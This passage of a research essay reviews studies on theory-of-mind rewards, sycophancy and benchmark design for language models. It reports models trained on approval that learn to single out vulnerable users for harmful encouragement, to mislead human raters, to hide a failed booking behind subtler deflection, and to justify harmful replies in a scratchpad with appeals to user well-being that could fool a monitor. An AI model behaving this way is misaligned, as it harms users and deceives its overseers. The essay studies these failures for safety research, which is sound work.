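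| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting gets the highest reward, so training will tend to produce it if the model can tell the two groups apart. A company that tracked only average approval would see a 1.2-point rise and might consider it an improvement.

This is uncomfortably close to functional theory of mind, because the model inferred something about the user and acted on it successfully, if success means getting a thumbs-up. If a theory-of-mind reward made a model better at telling users apart, it could make later training that rewards approval more dangerous.

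Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. Scores often didn't change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. This is probably because benchmark questions seldom contain the cues that trigger the behavior.

When the researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad to reason in, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A monitor that read only these stated motives might conclude that the model cared about the user.

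### Human raters and warm models

All the users in that study were language models. Wen and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and found that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to persuade people that its wrong answers are right. They also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the factual questions, this reward didn't encourage good explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

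The people who supply the training data seem to favour flattery only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three human-preference datasets by how strongly they validated the user. People preferred the more validating of two answers about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest where the user was right.

But training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Suppose a reward model learns only the 59% preference. By the RLHF formula, a validating answer then scores about 0.35 points higher than a challenging one. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

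π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × e^(reward / β)

If the starting model validates half the time, the best policy validates about 67% of the time when β is 0.5 and 97% when β is 0.1. Real reward models respond to much more than validation, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a similar formal result, that optimizing against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data.

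The problem has also reached a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of its sycophancy.

Another possible cause is a warm style. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion.

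Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warm replies cause the loss of reliability. They fine-tuned three 8B models on similar conversations with the original replies instead of warm rewrites, and reliability often fell just as much. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, Llama lost nine points whether it was trained on the original or the warm replies. The researchers attribute the decline to the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual test questions.

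But Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control, in which they trained three larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Together, the two controls suggest that this kind of fine-tuning can damage small models whatever the tone, and that warmth probably adds some damage in larger ones, though how much is still unknown.

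### Tests closer to a theory-of-mind reward

None of the studies by Williams, Wen or Ibrahim used an explicit theory-of-mind reward, and the GPT-4o incident didn't test one. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval from simulated users, Wen and colleagues trained on a flawed stand-in for human judgment, and Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning without a reward. Their results show that training for approval or warmth can make a model less truthful, and that a model can learn to exploit differences between users. They don't show whether adding a reward for correct inferences would make these problems better or worse. The 2024 models are also old by now, so their results are best read as demonstrating the incentive.

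Two experiments from 2026 come closer. In one, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model using GRPO and a judge model. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy, but some of the criteria called for it anyway. The criterion for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under the one for user-centricity, the judge had to "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which in the Python example would mean reinstalling the package.

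The researchers trained one model to follow each value and another to follow its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained toward the opposites. Training with a neutral judge resulted in a rate of 37.9%. The gap between the value and opposite models was small on average, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. The gap for supportiveness was 6 points.

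The researchers picked these values because they were likely to produce the effect, whereas 20 random values gave gaps in both directions. So the danger comes from how a judge's instructions define a value, and designers can check those instructions before training.

The other experiment, by Shi and colleagues, includes a reward for understanding the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a persona, a situation and a message, then wrote a short analysis of the user followed by a reply. A judge model scored whether the analysis captured the user's point of view, whether the reply was warm and well expressed, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of these scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply, so warmth alone can't make up for misreading the user. For example, scores of 0.25, 1 and 1 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean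 of 0.5.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counseling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Resisting agreement with the user | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Honesty under pressure | 26% | 20% |
| Factual recall | 35% | 29% |
| Medical knowledge | 61% | 63% |

After training with the reward, the model scored as kinder and slightly more sycophantic, but the evidence for increased sycophancy is weak. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 3.6% to 3.1% on a 900-question test, a difference of only four or five answers. More importantly, the original model already gave the sycophantic answer more than 96% of the time, so the test had little room to show an increase. The honesty test had only 125 questions. The fall in factual recall, about 30 answers out of 500, is the most solid of the losses, but it measures forgetting rather than flattery. All of these results come from a single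 training run, which Shi and colleagues call preliminary.

A third study, *Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), tested models that other researchers had already trained on simulated moods. It compared two of these RLVER models with two untrained ones over a total of 480 conversations with simulated users who gaslit the models, escalated conflicts or demanded unconditional validation. The RLVER model trained with PPO and written reasoning scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size. But the two models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they tracked the user's emotions.

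The model seems to have learned to improve users' moods without getting better at recognising them, though this is hard to reconcile with the trained model detecting hidden intentions 47% more often. The tracking measure covers only what is visible in the model's output, so the researchers decline to draw conclusions about internal understanding. A good final score also doesn't show whether the model resisted users who demanded validation. A decisive test would start with a model that usually resists endorsing users' false claims, train it with mood rewards, and count how often it then endorses such claims from simulated users.

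### What models do with knowledge about the user

If a theory-of-mind reward works, the model knows more about each user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimated the effect of such knowledge by giving 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of a simulated user just before the user's message. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages in which the user welcomed it.

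Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found something similar with real users. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 people, then had models explain political topics with and without that history. With the history, the explanations reflected a person's views more closely, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views accurately.

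But knowledge of the user doesn't necessarily have this effect. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus. Both models received the same information, so the difference must come from how they had learned to use it.

Inferring a user's false belief also lets a model correct it. A sycophantic model can do what the Python user asks without understanding them, but an assistant has to notice the mistake to explain it. BASIS rewards the solution as well as the inference, and its trained model corrected the developer with the database problem instead of agreeing. A model that was bad at reading users would flatter them less precisely, but it would also be worse at finding their mistakes.

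Theory-of-mind rewards make a model better at both flattering and correcting users, and the rest of the reward largely determines which one it learns to do. It therefore seems wrong to conclude that theory-of-mind rewards cause sycophancy.

### Remedies and feedback in hindsight

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training the model on them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model learned to replace lying that the booking had worked with a subtler tactic, asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The added data did improve scores on the safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

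A more promising approach is to have someone other than the user whose mental state the model infers score its responses. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator. RLVER lacks this protection because its simulated user supplies the reward. A separate scorer, as in Echo-N1, restores some of it, although a model can still learn general ways to exploit the scorer.

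Training directly on corrections also helps a little. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples that were firm with mistaken users and warm with distressed ones. The model then resisted agreeing with the user 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%, which was their largest improvement from fine-tuning.

Another approach is to delay feedback. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight simulation, in which evaluators give feedback after seeing the simulated consequences of the advice. To use invented numbers, suppose users in the booking task give a thumbs-up 90% of the time when falsely told that the flight is booked, and 30% of the time when told about the error. If the feedback came after the simulated user reached the airport, approval might fall to 5% for the lie and rise to 60% for the honest reply. The honest reply would then have the higher advantage under GRPO, so later feedback can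 reverse the incentive without an explicit rule against lying.

Hindsight helps only if the simulation gets the consequences right and runs for long enough. In the risky-choice setting, simulated users already gave some of their feedback after they had acted. A user who tried smoking enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly, so the model learned to hide the drawbacks. To reverse that incentive, the simulation would have to continue until the smoker fell ill or tried to quit.

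## Testing whether a reward measures understanding

A model can give good advice without understanding the person who asked for it, so feedback on how the advice turned out isn't enough to show understanding. Some researchers test for understanding by changing a detail that should affect the answers of a model that tracks what people think, then checking whether the answers change in the right way. Others choose a person's motive or priorities in advance, build a situation around them, and check whether the model guesses them correctly.

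### Changing a few words so that the answer flips

Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 find the words in a story that determine the answer, rewrite them so that a different answer becomes correct, and check the result. In one OpenToM story, Matthew loves bananas and someone moves a banana away from him, so his attitude is negative. If he hated bananas, he would presumably be pleased. A model that has only learned that people dislike losing things would give the same answer to both versions.

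| Model | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, rewritten | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 46.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| Supervised | 83.1% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

On OpenToM, the supervised model's score fell by 17.1 points, and the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell by 7.9. The untrained model's score didn't fall, but only because it was already so low. We can therefore learn little from a small drop unless the original score was high.

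Flip consistency takes this into account. It is the share of correctly answered originals for which the model also gets the rewritten version right. Zhong and colleagues report a lower bound on it:

lower bound = (accuracy on originals + accuracy on rewrites − 1) / accuracy on originals

Suppose a model gets 89 of 100 originals right and 81 of the rewrites. In the worst case, all 19 of its mistakes on the rewrites are on stories it originally got right, which leaves 70 of the 89 right both times, or 79%. The same calculation gives 59% for the supervised model. On ToMATO, the lower bounds are 84% and 70%.

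The true figures could be higher, but the reinforcement learning model got at most 81 of its 89 pairs right (91%), and the supervised model got at most 66 of its 83 (79%). The two ranges barely touch, so the model trained with reinforcement learning is almost certainly more consistent. The supervised model did respond to many of the changes, though. If every question had two options, a model that always repeated its original answer would get only 17% of the rewrites right.

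Some of the rewritten stories were also flawed. The researchers reviewed the remaining mistakes of the model trained with reinforcement learning and found that most came from stories whose edits left the right answer unclear. That model's drop shrinks without those stories, but the supervised model's drop might shrink too.

This test would miss a shortcut that depends on the same words as the right answer. In the story where Noah leaves first and the carrot starts in the basket, changing the starting place to a drawer changes both Noah's belief and the first-exit rule's answer to the drawer. To catch that rule, the edit has to change the right answer but not the rule's answer, for example by asking about someone who left later. Such an edit is hard to design unless the shortcut is already known.

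Zhong and colleagues also checked which sentences the model drew on. In 100 stories, three PhD students marked the sentences that determine the answer. In 89% of cases, these sentences were among the three that the model trained with reinforcement learning weighted most heavily while writing its reply. This is encouraging, but the study gives no comparable figure for the other models, and a model taking a shortcut may well use the same sentences.

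### Giving the reasoning to another model

A model can write sensible reasoning and get its answer some other way. One check is to give the reasoning to a weaker model and see whether it helps. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, which improved a lot on fourth-order questions even after they removed the conclusion from the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues gave their trained model's reasoning, without the final answer, to the untrained version of the same model.

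| Model | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| Untrained, with borrowed reasoning | 74.7% | 82.0% |
| Trained | 89.1% | 90.0% |

On both datasets, another model given the trained model's reasoning achieved about two thirds of the gain from training. Most of what the trained model learned therefore appears in the reasoning it writes.

However, the text could describe a shortcut. Suppose it reads, "Hannah left first. The carrot was in the basket at the time." Almost any reader will answer "the basket", and on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions that will usually be right, even though the text doesn't mention what anyone thinks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what their test transfers. Zhong's version is more convincing because its datasets passed the shortcut audit, but it has the same weakness.

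The test also can't show that the trained model used its reasoning to choose an answer. In about 15% of the errors that Zhong and colleagues examined, the model reasoned correctly and then picked the wrong option. A stronger test would alter the reasoning halfway through, say by adding that Noah saw the carrot move, and let the trained model finish. If it still answered "the basket", its answer probably didn't depend much on the reasoning.

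### Supplying true and shuffled beliefs

BASIS can test whether a model uses the user's belief once it has been told what that belief is. Before asking for a solution, Ruan and colleagues gave models one of four sets of information: the user's true belief and profile, only the belief, only the profile, or the belief and profile from a different, randomly chosen case. They measured how much the solution score changed compared with giving no extra information.

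True information generally helped, and shuffled information lowered the average score of every model tested. So the models benefit from information that fits the user, not merely from having some text about a user in the prompt.

Shuffling is a crude control, though. If the Python user's profile describes someone cooking with sesame paste, a model could do worse just because the prompt makes no sense. A more informative control would attribute a plausible but wrong belief about the same problem to the user, such as that the package is corrupt when the user actually thinks it is missing. Including the user's actual belief may also help merely because saying that the user *thinks* the package is missing suggests that it isn't.

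The researchers supply the belief, so this test can't detect a model that is bad at inferring one. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing inference. They gave Qwen3-8B beliefs and profiles that other models had inferred, and its solutions improved in most cases, by as much as 12.6 points on cultural misunderstandings. But they first scored the candidate inferences and selected among them, so the result shows how much good inferences can help, not how much typical ones do.

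### Current models with and without the instruction to infer

Ruan and colleagues scored solutions from six models with and without an instruction to first infer the user's belief and profile. The scores below are averages over the four domains. The last column shows scores with both the instruction and ten turns of history.

| Model | Solution only | Infer first | Infer first, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
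| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The instruction helped every model, by between 2 and 13 points. These are recent models, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have stronger ones.

History helped much more than the instruction, adding another 14 to 31 points. This makes the low scores in the first column weaker evidence of poor reasoning, because even a perfect reasoner would often guess wrong about the user from only one request and an error message.

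The comparison doesn't show that inferring the user's belief caused the improvement. An instruction to infer what the user believes also suggests that the user might be mistaken, and in BASIS the user is always mistaken. Testing a prompt that said only "check whether this request rests on a mistake" would separate the two explanations. The benchmark also needs matching cases in which the user is right. Qwen3.8-27B's scores warrant extra caution because the same model was the judge.

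### The argument that most benchmarks are broken

Riemer and colleagues, who ran the rock-paper-scissors experiment, think it is misguided to test models by asking them questions about beliefs. They point out that such benchmarks copy tests designed for people. If a child can say where Sally will look for her marble, we expect the child to use that knowledge when playing with Sally. Language models needn't be consistent in this way, so a correct answer is weak evidence about what they will do. Riemer and colleagues argue that a benchmark should instead measure whether a model adapts to its partner.

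Their evidence came from models that are now old, but BASIS found a similar gap in models from 2026. Ruan and colleagues also cite the argument as a reason to score solutions.

One reply is that outcomes don't reliably measure understanding either. With ten turns of history, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78 for its solutions to tasks about personal preferences but only 44 for describing the user. It could often solve the problem without an accurate picture of the person. The simple table-based program that won at rock-paper-scissors is an even clearer example of success without understanding.

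Another reply is that a bad outcome doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have misread the user, or read them correctly and planned badly, and the two problems need different training. Riemer and colleagues seem right that question scores aren't enough, but without the questions it would be much harder to work out what to fix.

An outcome can be easy to measure but still be the wrong one to reward. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that deal with other parties on a user's behalf. The agents usually complete the task, so a reward for task completion would score them highly, but they often accept poor deals or inconvenient meeting times. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

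Results are more encouraging on tasks where several agents each hold part of the information. When Ruan and colleagues prompted agents to consider what the others might be thinking, two models improved by 4 to 8 points on two such benchmarks. These benchmarks score the result of the collaboration, so the agents can't gain just by writing plausible descriptions of each other.

### A colleague's hidden motive

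People often ask assistants about someone who isn't in the conversation. An employee might ask why a colleague keeps criticising their work. The colleague may be hostile or trying to help, but the assistant has only the employee's account.

Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, turns this into a test with a known answer:

1. The researchers give a simulated person, the target, a hidden motive.
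2. The target interacts with other simulated people, one of whom represents the user.
3. The simulated user tells the assistant what happened.
4. The assistant infers the target's motive, and the researchers compare its answer with the one they assigned.

They can also make the user more confident or more insecure, which changes how the user describes the same kind of event.

*AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that Google tested 12 models and released a dataset of more than 20,000 examples. The models were clearly more accurate when they could observe events directly than when the user described them, and less accurate still when the user's account was biased. Some endorsed baseless suspicions. The models also tended to need more detail than people do to reach the right judgement. The article gives no accuracy figures, so the size of these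 effects is unclear.

Comparing the two conditions separates two kinds of failure. A model that does badly even when it sees everything can't infer motives. If it does badly only with the user's account, it either trusts the user too much or doesn't have enough information. Unlike most of the tests above, this one also penalises flattery, because an assistant that agrees with a suspicious employee gets the wrong answer whenever the colleague meant well.

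More turns of conversation didn't reliably help. The models could ask questions, but they tended to stay consistent with what they had already said and sometimes became more committed to an early mistake. In BASIS, by contrast, longer histories helped a lot. The difference is probably that BASIS's histories contain new evidence, such as the results of failed fixes, whereas Google's simulated user can only say more about events from the same point of view.

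This setup would still have flaws as a reward. If most of the simulated colleagues mean well, a model could score highly by always being reassuring, so the motives need to be balanced. The user's account may also leave out the one detail that would reveal the colleague's motive. In that case, the reward penalises a sensible answer that happens to be wrong, unless the model is allowed to say how confident it is.

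### Negotiators who follow the conversation

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses negotiations to compare what agents know about a conversation with what they know about each other. Two agents bargain over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each has a private table showing how many points every outcome is worth to it. The researchers therefore know each side's true priorities and can calculate how good every possible deal is.

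They ran 160 negotiations. Then they had a model play each side and answer questions about the other, given the transcript and its own side's points.

It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did much better when asked what the partner believed about its own top priority, and its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time. For example, if a candidate cared most about the start date but the employer thought it was the salary, the candidate's side often identified the employer's mistaken belief.

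The agents' 72.5% accuracy at predicting their partners' beliefs is more impressive than Li and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the agents track the conversation better than what their partners think. An agent that always assumed its partner had read it correctly would match the partner's belief only when that belief was true, which was 51.2% of the time. To reach 72.5%, the agents must have predicted at least 43% of their partners' *wrong* beliefs, whereas choosing at random among the four wrong issues would get 25%. The Sally-Anne test measures the same ability to recognize that someone else believes something false.

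But the same model answered for both sides, so high agreement might only mean that it interpreted the same transcript the same way twice. If a misleading remark made the salary look important, the model could be misled when playing the employer and repeat the error when asked what the employer thinks. Using a different model for each side would test this explanation.

The 51.2% is also hard to judge because the agents had permission to misrepresent their priorities in half of the negotiations, and nobody has worked out how well a perfect reader of these transcripts would do.

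Another of their experiments avoids that problem. They had the model read a transcript as an outsider with its own stake in such deals, and changed only the outsider's private points. These points contain no information about the negotiator, so the model's answers should not have changed. But the model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when the two were opposed. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a different tone made a difference of 5.3 percentage points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference.

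The model was apparently filling gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. A theory-of-mind reward can encourage this if the people in the training data want the same things as the model. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed preferences. Designers could also balance their training data between the two.

The agents were polite and reached a deal 96.2% of the time. But in 76.6% of those deals, they missed the best outcome on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing, about as often as if they had picked a random deal acceptable to both. A judge that grades how cooperative a conversation sounds would probably have scored them highly anyway.

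### Turning the tests into rewards

Some of these tests could become part of the reward. For example, training might reward a model only if it answers both the original and rewritten versions of a story correctly. A model that ignores the change would then get no reward, and guessing on a two-option question would succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%. But success would also be rarer, so more groups of rollouts would fail entirely and give the model nothing to learn from.

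Rewarding the reasoning itself is harder. Zhong and colleagues gave the model an extra point for labelling whose mind each level of a question is about, but this brought only small gains. Training with a newer algorithm, DAPO, instead of GRPO and with no special reward did slightly better on OpenToM and slightly worse on ToMATO.

For conversations, a reward could depend on how useful the inferred belief is. The policy would describe what the user believes, a separate model would use the description to propose a solution, and the reward would be how much better that solution is than one proposed without the description. This would reward the policy for inferring beliefs that matter for the task. But the policy would soon learn to include the solution in the description, as in "The user doesn't realise that they should switch environments." The designers would have to filter out such hints,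 and training would then reward any hints the filter missed.

Once a test is used as a reward, it is no longer an independent check. If a model trains on rewritten stories, its score on more of them measures how well it learned that task, and a different test is needed to find out whether it understands people.

### Separate judges and real users

The same principle applies to judges. If one model grades the answers in training and another grades them in testing, the difference between the gains they measure shows roughly how much the policy learned about its training judge. EIBench's 8B model kept about nine tenths of its gain when a different model played the user. That is reassuring, but both simulators are language models and may respond well to the same answers.

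Simulated users can also make the same choices as real people for different reasons. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) examined a test of sunscreen concepts and found that the reasons real people gave helped predict their choices. Reasons produced by language models didn't reliably show the same pattern. An assistant might therefore learn something false about why people buy a sunscreen from a simulated customer, even if that customer picks the same one as a real customer.

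Tests with real people are the obvious remedy, but they need to measure more than satisfaction. Li and colleagues point out that users who read the transcript or filled in a satisfaction survey wouldn't notice the value their agents had lost. A better test would measure whether the problem went away and, before users learn the answer, ask them what they had believed.

A practical first step would be to repeat Ruan and colleagues' study of real coding sessions, using a model before and after theory-of-mind training and not telling the annotators which was which.

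But they would need a larger sample. The original study covered only 100 sessions, and the agent dealt with nine of the 47 flawed requests (19%), so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 33%. To reliably detect an improvement from 19% to 30%, they would need about 240 flawed requests for each version of the model, or around 500 sessions each. Experts would have to read a lot of sessions, but that would cost much less than training a model on the wrong reward. They should also count how often each version "corrects" users whose instructions were fine.
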